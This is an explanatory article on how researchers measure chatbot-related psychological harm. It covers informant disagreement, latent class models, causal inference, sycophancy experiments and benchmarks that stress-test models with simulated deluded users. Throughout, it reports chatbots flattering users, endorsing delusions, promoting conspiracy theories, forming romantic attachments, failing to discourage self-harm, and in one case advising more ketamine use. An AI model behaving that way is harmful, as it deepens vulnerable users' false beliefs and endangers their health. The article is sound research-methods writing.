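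Using a difference score also means assuming that the two reports have equal and opposite effects. If "child minus mother" is used to predict antisocial behavior, a mother's report of more rule-breaking must lower the prediction. But mothers who reported more rule-breaking had children with more antisocial behavior. Laird and De Los Reyes checked 20 difference-score analyses against the conditions needed to interpret them, and none met every condition.

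The same problem affects the discrepancy scores in dementia research and one of the Italian results on schizophrenia. Bucci and colleagues found that patients coped worse in daily life if they rated their thinking problems as milder than their informants did. But the daily-life scores also came from a caregiver's judgment. A pessimistic caregiver could therefore produce both the gap between the ratings and the low daily-life score, even if the patient's insight had no effect on how he coped.

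Polynomial regression keeps the two reports separate. If U is the user's rating and R is the relative's, the model is:

outcome = b₀ + b₁U + b₂R + b₃U² + b₄UR + b₅R²

The term b₄UR, called an interaction, tests whether the relative's report means something different depending on what the user reports. The model includes squared terms because a curved effect of one report can otherwise look like an interaction. Suppose a study finds no curved effects and predicts the number of workdays missed in the next month as 2 + 0.2U + 0.8R − 0.1UR. A high rating from the relative would then predict many more missed days when the user does not report harm. If the relative rates the harm at 8, the prediction is 8.4 missed days when the user rates it at 0 and 3.6 when the user also rates it at 8.

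Laird and De Los Reyes found five significant interactions among the 18 they tested, when chance alone would produce about one. Depression was highest among children who reported a lot of rule-breaking while their mothers reported little. Antisocial behavior was highest when both reported a lot. The meaning of a disagreement can therefore vary, even within one study. The children also reported both outcomes, which may have made their reports of rule-breaking look more predictive than their mothers' reports. A study of chatbot users should take its outcome from a third source, such as an employer's attendance records.

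### When both accounts are right

Andres De Los Reyes, a psychologist at the University of Maryland, has argued for years that researchers are too quick to treat disagreement between informants as error. A child may be disruptive at home and calm at school, so his mother and teacher can disagree and both be right. *Integrating multi-informant reports of youth mental health* (Charamut, Racz and colleagues, 2022), which De Los Reyes co-wrote, points out that averages, and rules that require a report from either informant or from both, treat only what informants share as meaningful and discard the rest. It cites a study that observed children directly and found that those whose parents, but not teachers, reported disruptive behavior tended to be disruptive with their parents and not with other adults.

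They distinguish disagreements that reveal something about the person from those that come from a faulty questionnaire or a biased informant. Telling them apart requires evidence beyond the two reports, such as those observations of children.

Charamut and colleagues tested a method for separating the reasons informants disagree, which Helena Kraemer and colleagues proposed in 2003. It requires informants who differ both in where they see the person and in whether they are describing themselves or someone else. The study had 134 adolescents, their parents, and strangers who watched videos of the adolescents talking to research staff who played unfamiliar peers. All three groups filled in the same six questionnaires on social anxiety and related problems. A statistical analysis divided their answers into one part common to all three groups, one that depended on the setting, and one that depended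 on whether people were rating themselves. Each part was consistent across the six questionnaires and had its own pattern of links to other measures.

A study that asks only a chatbot user and his wife cannot determine whether they disagree because she sees him only at home or because he cannot see himself clearly. Adding a colleague helps. If the wife and the colleague both describe a change that the user denies, the more likely explanation is that he cannot see himself clearly. If the user and the colleague agree that he is working normally while his wife describes sleepless nights, all three may be right. *Cross-Informant Agreement and Discrepancies in ADHD Assessment During Adolescence* advises clinicians to record each report separately, along with what the informant had a chance to observe and whether informants could have influenced one another, before combining the reports.

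De Los Reyes's argument applies better to behavior than to beliefs. Brooks could be distracted at work, guarded with his brother and exuberant with his best friend, and an accurate study would record all three. But whether his theory could break encryption did not depend on the setting. Most of the evidence also comes from children and adolescents, although a Norwegian study, *Carer involvement in the assessment of personal recovery*, applies the same reasoning to adults with severe mental illness and their carers.

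### Estimating the truth from the pattern of answers

If nobody can establish who was harmed, researchers can still estimate how many people were by using a latent class model. The model assumes that users belong to two hidden groups, harmed and unharmed, and that each source has some chance of reporting harm in each group. A computer then searches for the group sizes and reporting chances that best reproduce how often each combination of the sources' answers occurs.

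Two sources are too few for this. The answers from users and informants form four combinations, and because the four counts must add up to 10,000, they provide only three independent numbers. The model has five unknowns: the share of users harmed, and the sensitivity and specificity of each source. Many solutions therefore fit the data perfectly. In the example, 1% of users are actually harmed, but the model would predict exactly the same four counts if informants were always right and all 1,060 users they reported were harmed. In that case, 10.6% of users would be harmed and self-report would detect only 7% of them.

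A third source, such as a transcript classifier, gives eight combinations and so seven independent numbers, which is just enough for the model's seven unknowns. But simple latent class models also assume that the sources make independent errors. Suppose the company trained its classifier on cases that relatives had reported, and the classifier makes the same mistakes as relatives and flags the same 1,060 users. These two sources always agree with each other and often disagree with the user. The best-fitting solution, which matches the data perfectly, is then that relatives and the classifier make no errors and 10.6% of users are harmed. That estimate is more than ten times too high.

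Real sources would seldom copy each other so completely, but partial copying causes the same kind of error. A novelist's wife who reads the transcript of his thriller may be alarmed by the same passages that mislead the classifier. With only three sources, fitting the model leaves no spare data for detecting the problem. Estimates from overlapping lists of cases have the same weakness.

*Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues, 2023) reports simulations of what happens when a model ignores errors that tests for an infectious disease share. Each simulated study gave 500 patients four similar blood tests and one unrelated laboratory culture. The culture was the most specific test, correctly clearing 99% of uninfected patients. When the blood tests shared errors among infected patients and the model ignored this,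 it underestimated the culture's specificity because it treated the blood tests' agreement as evidence against the culture. Its 95% interval for the culture's specificity contained the true value in only 8% of simulations, compared with 97% when the model allowed for the shared errors. In a chatbot study, a model could similarly underestimate the accuracy of a source that disagrees with the others when it is the only one not based on the transcript.

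Treating the culture as perfect gave even worse results, so a flawed latent class model can still be better than trusting one source completely. Keddie and colleagues recommend allowing for shared errors even when researchers are unsure whether they exist, since this reduced precision only slightly for most of the tests. But a model that allows for shared errors has more unknowns and requires more sources or outside information. Their most flexible model also failed to run properly in 3% to 13% of simulations. In *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026) test an alternative for when nobody knows which tests share errors. It includes a term for each possible pair of tests and pulls the terms toward zero unless the data support them.

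It is better to start with how each source got its information, as *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* also advises. Researchers can question relatives before they see the log, record which of them have already read it, and train the classifier on cases that did not come from relatives. They can also compare the model's estimate with that from the two-phase interviews. If the model's estimate is 10% and the interview estimate is 1%, shared errors are a likely reason for the difference, and the interview estimate is more reliable.

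## Testing whether the chatbot caused the change

A user can be badly harmed during months of heavy chatbot use even if the chatbot contributed nothing. For example, a man might lose his job and his marriage while talking to ChatGPT every night, but he would have lost both anyway because of a manic episode that had already begun. Whether the chatbot contributed depends on what would have happened if he had used a more careful chatbot, or none.

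### Illness can cause heavy use

Emerging psychosis or mania can cause heavy chatbot use, a possibility called reverse causation. Someone who has stopped sleeping and feels he has discovered something important has the time and the motive to write to a chatbot all night. Mehta and colleagues point out that television and radio have also shaped what people's delusions are about without necessarily causing them.

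Suppose chatbots cause no psychosis, and 100 of 100,000 people become psychotic for other reasons. If 60 of the 100 start using a chatbot heavily as they fall ill, and 5% of the other 99,900 are also heavy users, then 60 of 5,055 heavy users (1.2%) are psychotic, compared with 40 of the 94,945 people who are not heavy users (0.04%). Heavy users have 28 times the rate of psychosis, even though chatbots caused none of the cases.

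Neither users nor their relatives can establish whether a chatbot caused the change. Allan Brooks can describe what he believed before and after May 2025, but neither he nor his brother saw how that month would have gone without ChatGPT. Clinicians who read accounts of such cases have the same problem. When the raters for Morrin and colleagues suspected a new mental illness, this showed at most that the illness was new, not that a chatbot had caused it. The Vanderbilt team also relied on judgment when it concluded from medical notes that a chatbot had worsened 28 patients' symptoms.

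Several causes can also work together. Chandra and colleagues describe Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe. On a chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Ketamine can distort a person's sense of reality, so the drug may explain some of his symptoms. But if he took more of it because of the chatbot, a researcher who adjusted for ketamine use would remove the part of the chatbot's effect that came through the drug.

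Conversation logs at least show what came first. In the logs that Mehta and colleagues studied, the chatbot's past messages helped predict the user's next one even after accounting for the user's own earlier messages, a pattern called Granger causality. But a hidden cause could also produce this pattern. After a sleepless night, for example, a user might ask more leading questions that don't yet count as delusional. The chatbot endorses the idea behind them, and an hour later the user states it outright. Lack of sleep might have led to both messages, even though the chatbot's came first and predicted the user's.

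Researchers also can't tell from the logs whether a different reply would have helped. Mehta and colleagues note that contradicting a delusion, the obvious alternative, is often ineffective.

### Experiments with a known answer

An experiment avoids reverse causation by randomly assigning people to different chatbots. If researchers also know the right answer to a question, they can measure whether people's beliefs about it became less accurate, without relying on them to notice the change.

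Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, had 557 people look for the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as numbers that rise by two. In each of three rounds, participants stated their guess and how likely it was to be right, from 0 to 100, and then got a new example from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The researchers varied how the chatbot chose its examples:

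| Chatbot's instructions | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Give random examples that fit the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Give examples that contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Give examples that confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on choosing examples | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who used the ordinary chatbot seldom found the rule but became more confident. An example chosen to fit a guess cannot show that the guess is wrong. If a survey had asked these users how the game was going, most would have had no reason to complain.

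The game lasted about five minutes, and its outcome had no consequences for participants. People given random examples were also more likely to leave before rating their final confidence (16%, compared with 2% of those given confirming examples), so the confidence figures are less reliable than the discovery rates. The experiment also can't show whether the ordinary chatbot left people worse off than working alone, because everyone used a chatbot.

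Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, did include a group without a chatbot, and their results are more reassuring. They gave 1,500 people a selection of 30 tasks, such as forecasting the stock market or dividing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. The chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together with the chatbot than without it. On tasks with a correct answer, the chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations.

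Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart. A version instructed to be even more sycophantic brought people together less than the original did, but it still did not push them significantly further apart than having no chatbot did.

The two experiments are compatible. In the number game the chatbot supplied only examples, while in many of the other tasks it had useful information, such as a figure close to the correct answer. People may also discount flattery they have learned to expect, since among those who used AI at least weekly, the chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together than it did among those who used AI less often. But average accuracy is a poor measure of rare harm, because it would still rise if a chatbot slightly improved the judgment of 999 people and convinced one that he had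 broken the world's encryption.

Chatbots can also move people toward false beliefs. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false. Belief rose by 11.9 points out of 100 when the researchers told the ordinary version of GPT-4o to argue for the theory, and fell by 12.9 when they told it to argue against it. Participants thought the chatbot that promoted the conspiracy had the stronger arguments. Telling that chatbot to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in belief to 4.6 points.

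These chatbots were instructed to persuade, so the experiments show how a chatbot can affect people's beliefs but not how it usually does. The experiments also had no comparison group that discussed a different topic, because earlier trials had found almost no change in such groups. *Just the Facts* (2026) did include one, whose members talked to an AI about the American medical system, firefighters, or cats and dogs. Including such a group helps separate the effect of what the chatbot wrote from the effect of spending time with it.

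### Three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot

Most experiments involve a single conversation. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies, one lasting three weeks, with 3,075 American adults. The researchers registered their plans for all five in advance.

| People | What they did | Main result |
|---|---|---|
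| 228 | Rated the support they would want from an AI or from someone close to them | They valued emotional support and recognition more from people, but practical information about equally |
| 391 | Discussed a personal problem with a sycophantic or neutral chatbot | They rated the sycophantic one higher on emotional support and recognition, but not on information |
| 592 | Did the same, then imagined discussing the problem with someone close to them | After the sycophantic chatbot, they expected to need more effort to be understood and felt less need to talk further |
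| 1,364 | Used a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot for three weeks, or none | The sycophantic chatbot shifted where people wanted to go for advice and lowered their satisfaction with other people |
| 500 | Tried all three styles without labels | 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one |

The neutral chatbot improves on the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, which compared constant approval with constant disapproval. All the chatbots ran on GPT-4o, but a second step removed any validating language from the neutral chatbot's replies.

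In the three-week study, people with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters. Ibrahim and colleagues chose topics where approval could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. They then measured how much more inclined people were to seek advice from friends and family than from the chatbot. On a 7-point scale, this gap was 0.37 points smaller with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. Satisfaction with real-life social interactions averaged 5.51 out of 7 with the sycophantic chatbot and 5.70 with the neutral one. A randomly chosen person from the sycophantic group would be less satisfied than one from the neutral group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the type of chatbot made no difference.

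This design is well suited to harm that people do not recognize, because the effect showed up in the comparison between groups. Participants only had to rate their social lives. They did not have to notice that they had changed or blame the chatbot.

Many other results were null. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the sycophantic one had no detectable effect on how much time people spent with others, how well other people seemed to understand them, or how open they were to being wrong. The satisfaction result was exploratory, so it needs repeating. A separate experiment with 1,099 people did not support one possible explanation for it, that the chatbot turned people against their friends. In that experiment, a single sycophantic conversation did not make participants blame the other person more.

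People without a chatbot answered only the first and last surveys, so the weekly results can show the effect of sycophancy but not the effect of using a chatbot. About 16% of people with a chatbot did not finish all 12 conversations. The effects were no stronger in people with weaker social ties or more trust in AI, but the study did not measure delusions. Its conversations had at most 20 turns, and the chatbot kept no memory from one to the next. Brooks talked with ChatGPT for about 300 hours over a similar number of weeks.

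### Why a trial would miss delusions

Suppose that 0.05% of users develop a delusion with a careful chatbot and 0.10% with a sycophantic one. The standard formula gives the number of people a trial needs in each group:

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 0.0005 and 0.001. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of finding a difference that does not exist, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). The formula gives about 47,000 people per group, or 94,000 in all. The three-week study had about 340 per group, so at these rates we would expect about 0.2 cases in one group and 0.3 in the other. Most likely there would be no cases in either group, whether or not sycophancy doubled the risk.

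Even 47,000 people per group is too few unless the researchers can identify every case without error. With a classifier that detects 90% of cases and correctly clears 99.9% of other users, false alarms would make the difference between the groups harder to detect, and the researchers would need about 130,000 people per group.

Trials of milder outcomes can be much smaller. The rates below are invented:

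| Outcome | Careful chatbot | Sycophantic chatbot | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusion, identified without error | 0.05% | 0.10% | 47,000 |
| Spending over $100 on a false claim | 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| Becoming much surer of a false claim | 10% | 20% | 200 |

A milder outcome is a useful substitute for a serious one only if the two change together. Mehta and colleagues note that many people hold delusional ideas, and that clinically important delusions differ mainly in how preoccupied and convinced the person is and how much distress the ideas cause. Conviction and preoccupation are therefore better substitutes than satisfaction or trust.

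Averages of these substitute measures can still misidentify which chatbot is more harmful. Suppose one chatbot makes every user 2 points surer of a false claim, while another makes 1% of users 40 points surer and doesn't affect the rest. The first has the larger average effect (2 points versus 0.4), but the second seems more likely to produce delusions. A trial should therefore also report how many people had large changes. Costello and colleagues did this in an experiment with a version of GPT-4o that had almost no safeguards. The chatbot had similar average effects whether it argued for or against a conspiracy theory, but belief moved by at least 40 points in 7% of people when it argued for one and in 16% when it argued against one.

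### Ethical trials and model updates

The most direct test would give vulnerable people a chatbot that endorses their delusions, which Mehta and colleagues rightly call unethical. Costello and colleagues could justify misleading their participants because they told them afterwards and had the chatbot correct its false claims. In the experiment with ordinary GPT-4o, participants' belief in the theory they had discussed was 3.2 points lower after the correction than at the start. But those participants had been unsure of the theory and had heard only one conversation in its favor, so a correction might not work for someone with psychosis.

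A trial can still test causation by comparing the current chatbot with one designed to be safer. Researchers could recruit people with a history of psychosis who already use a chatbot every day, and randomly assign them to keep the current version or switch to one that questions delusional claims. Nobody would be given a chatbot expected to be riskier than the one they already use. Clinicians would check on both groups, and an independent board would stop the trial if one group did clearly worse than the other. The trial is worth running because nobody can be sure in advance that the new version is better. Contradicting delusional claims can fail or drive a person away.

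Companies have enough users to study rare harm directly, since 47,000 people is a tiny share of ChatGPT's users. When a company releases a new version to some users before others, it can choose them at random and compare the two groups. OpenAI tried its sycophantic update of April 2025 on a small group first, so it could have compared that group with other users on late-night use or letters to officials about discoveries.

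Outside researchers usually have only the release dates, and other things change at the same time, as they did at Vanderbilt. A comparison group helps separate the effect of an update from those other changes. Suppose the rate of harm rises from 0.05% to 0.08% among users who receive an update, and from 0.05% to 0.06% over the same weeks among users of a chatbot that did not change. News coverage or the season might explain 0.01 percentage points of the first rise, which leaves 0.02 points for the update. This assumes that the two groups would have changed equally without the update, and people who switch chatbots because of it can distort the comparison.

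The update also has to last long enough to explain the change. The April 2025 version lasted only days, so it alone could hardly account for a belief that took three weeks to develop.

### Tests that need no human user

Researchers can also test a chatbot by sending it the messages a deluded user might write and scoring the replies. Nobody has to report anything, and no vulnerable person is at risk. The three best-documented tests differ mainly in where the user's messages come from:

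| Test | Who writes the user's messages | Can the user react to the tested chatbot? |
|---|---|---|
| psychosis-bench (2025) | A clinician, in advance | No |
| DelusionEval (2026) | Real users, in past conversations with other chatbots | No |
| SIM-VAIL (2026) | A language model playing a patient | Yes, but it has instructions to provoke bad replies |

*The Psychogenic Machine* introduced Psychosis-bench and used it to test eight models in September 2025. The benchmark has 16 scripted conversations of 12 turns. In each, the user begins lonely or curious, develops a delusion and ends by asking for help with something dangerous. The user states the delusion and the intention openly in half of the scripts and disguises them as ordinary requests in the other half. Another language model scored each reply from 0 to 2 on how far it confirmed the delusion (0 for challenging it, 2 for amplifying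 it) and on how far it helped with the harmful plan. It also scored whether the reply suggested getting help.

The average score for confirming delusions was 0.91. Claude Sonnet 4 did best (0.26) and Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst (1.34). In 40% of the conversations, the chatbot never suggested getting help. The chatbots' replies were significantly worse for the disguised scripts than for the open ones. These results are mainly of historical interest because all eight models have successors. Fixed scripts also become less useful over time. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* warns that once developers train models on a set of prompts, good scores on those prompts are weaker evidence of how the models behave elsewhere.

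*DelusionEval* uses real conversations instead, from the logs of 18 people who reported psychological harm. The tested model receives up to 20 messages from a log and writes the next reply. A judge, GPT-5.1, scores the reply for one of 16 behaviors, such as endorsing a delusion or expressing romantic feelings for the user. The test then returns to the original log for the next message, so the model's own reply never affects what follows. These are the shares of replies with delusional behavior:

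| Source of the replies | Share |
|---|---|
| Original chatbots, mostly GPT-4o | 86.2% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.2% |

The drop from 86.2% to 15.6% overstates the progress. The researchers chose passages in which the original chatbot had behaved badly, so almost any new set of replies would look better. GPT-4o's own rate fell to 50.3% on a second try, so that figure is the fairer starting point. The test also left out features of the real product, such as memory of earlier conversations. This may account for part of the drop, so the test may understate how often deployed chatbots behave badly.

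GPT-5.4 is still far better than GPT-4o on this measure, but newer or larger models are not better at everything. In the test, which also covered Gemini 3.1, Claude Opus 4.7 showed relationship behaviors, such as romantic attachment, in 27.0% of replies, compared with 13.6% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Adding 350 earlier messages to the conversation raised the rate of failing to discourage self-harm in users with suicidal thoughts from 30.0% to 41.1%. Because progress has been uneven, models released since then may not score better.

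The judge's accuracy is also uncertain. *DelusionEval* relies on Moore and colleagues' figures for agreement with human raters, which they obtained with a different judge model, Gemini 3 Flash.

### What "clinically validated" means

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, August 2026) describes the third test, SIM-VAIL. The researchers created 30 simulated users by combining five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed or a risky plan approved. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each user in conversations of up to ten turns with nine chatbots, three times per chatbot, for a total of 810 conversations. Language models rated the chatbots' replies from 1 to 10 on 13 measures of risk, including one for concerning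 behavior in general.

The chatbots gave concerning replies most often to simulated users with psychosis or mania, and less often to healthy simulated users than to vulnerable ones. Scores for concerning replies generally rose as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average (1.02), followed by GPT-5 (3.02), and Grok 4 had the highest. Newer versions generally did better than older ones, except for Grok. Because Claude models had played the users and judged the replies, the researchers repeated the test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 in both roles. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose to 1.9 but was still the lowest.

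In the first version of the paper, only one human expert checked the ratings, according to the journal's *Peer Review File*. After the editors and reviewers asked for more, 27 clinicians rated a sample of the exchanges. Most found the simulated users' messages realistic. Their ratings of concerning behavior correlated at 0.49 with the automated judge's, compared with 0.41 between two clinicians rating the same reply. The judge is therefore about as reliable as another clinician, but clinicians agree only modestly. "Clinically validated" refers to these checks on the conversations and ratings, not to a comparison of the scores with patient outcomes.

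A reviewer also objected that rising scores did not prove that chatbot and user were influencing each other. In response, Weilnhammer and colleagues found the first seriously concerning reply in each suitable conversation, replaced it with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's next reply was less concerning than in an unaltered copy of the conversation. The *Peer Review File* reports a gap of about 0.4 to 0.7 points on the 10-point scale over the next five turns. This is good experimental evidence that one bad reply makes later ones worse, as the log analysis by Mehta and colleagues also suggests.

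The effect on the user is much less clear. The simulated user pushed only slightly less hard after the safer reply, and the researchers warn that it had instructions to keep pushing. A real person might have calmed down, argued or closed the app. The University of Oxford, where some of the researchers work, adds that the results do not show how often bad replies occur in ordinary use, because the test deliberately provokes them.

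None of the three projects compared its scores with harm to actual users. Psychosis-bench found that chatbots that confirmed delusions also tended to help with dangerous plans, but both scores describe only the chatbots' replies. *DelusionEval* warns that a good score is not evidence that a model is clinically safe.

A company could check whether the scores predict harm by releasing a new version to randomly chosen users. Suppose the old version endorses delusions in 50% of test replies and the new one in 15%. If the scores predict harm, raters who do not know which version each person used should find fewer cases of harm among users of the new one. Comparing the users of two companies' chatbots would not work, because people who are already becoming ill may prefer the more agreeable one.
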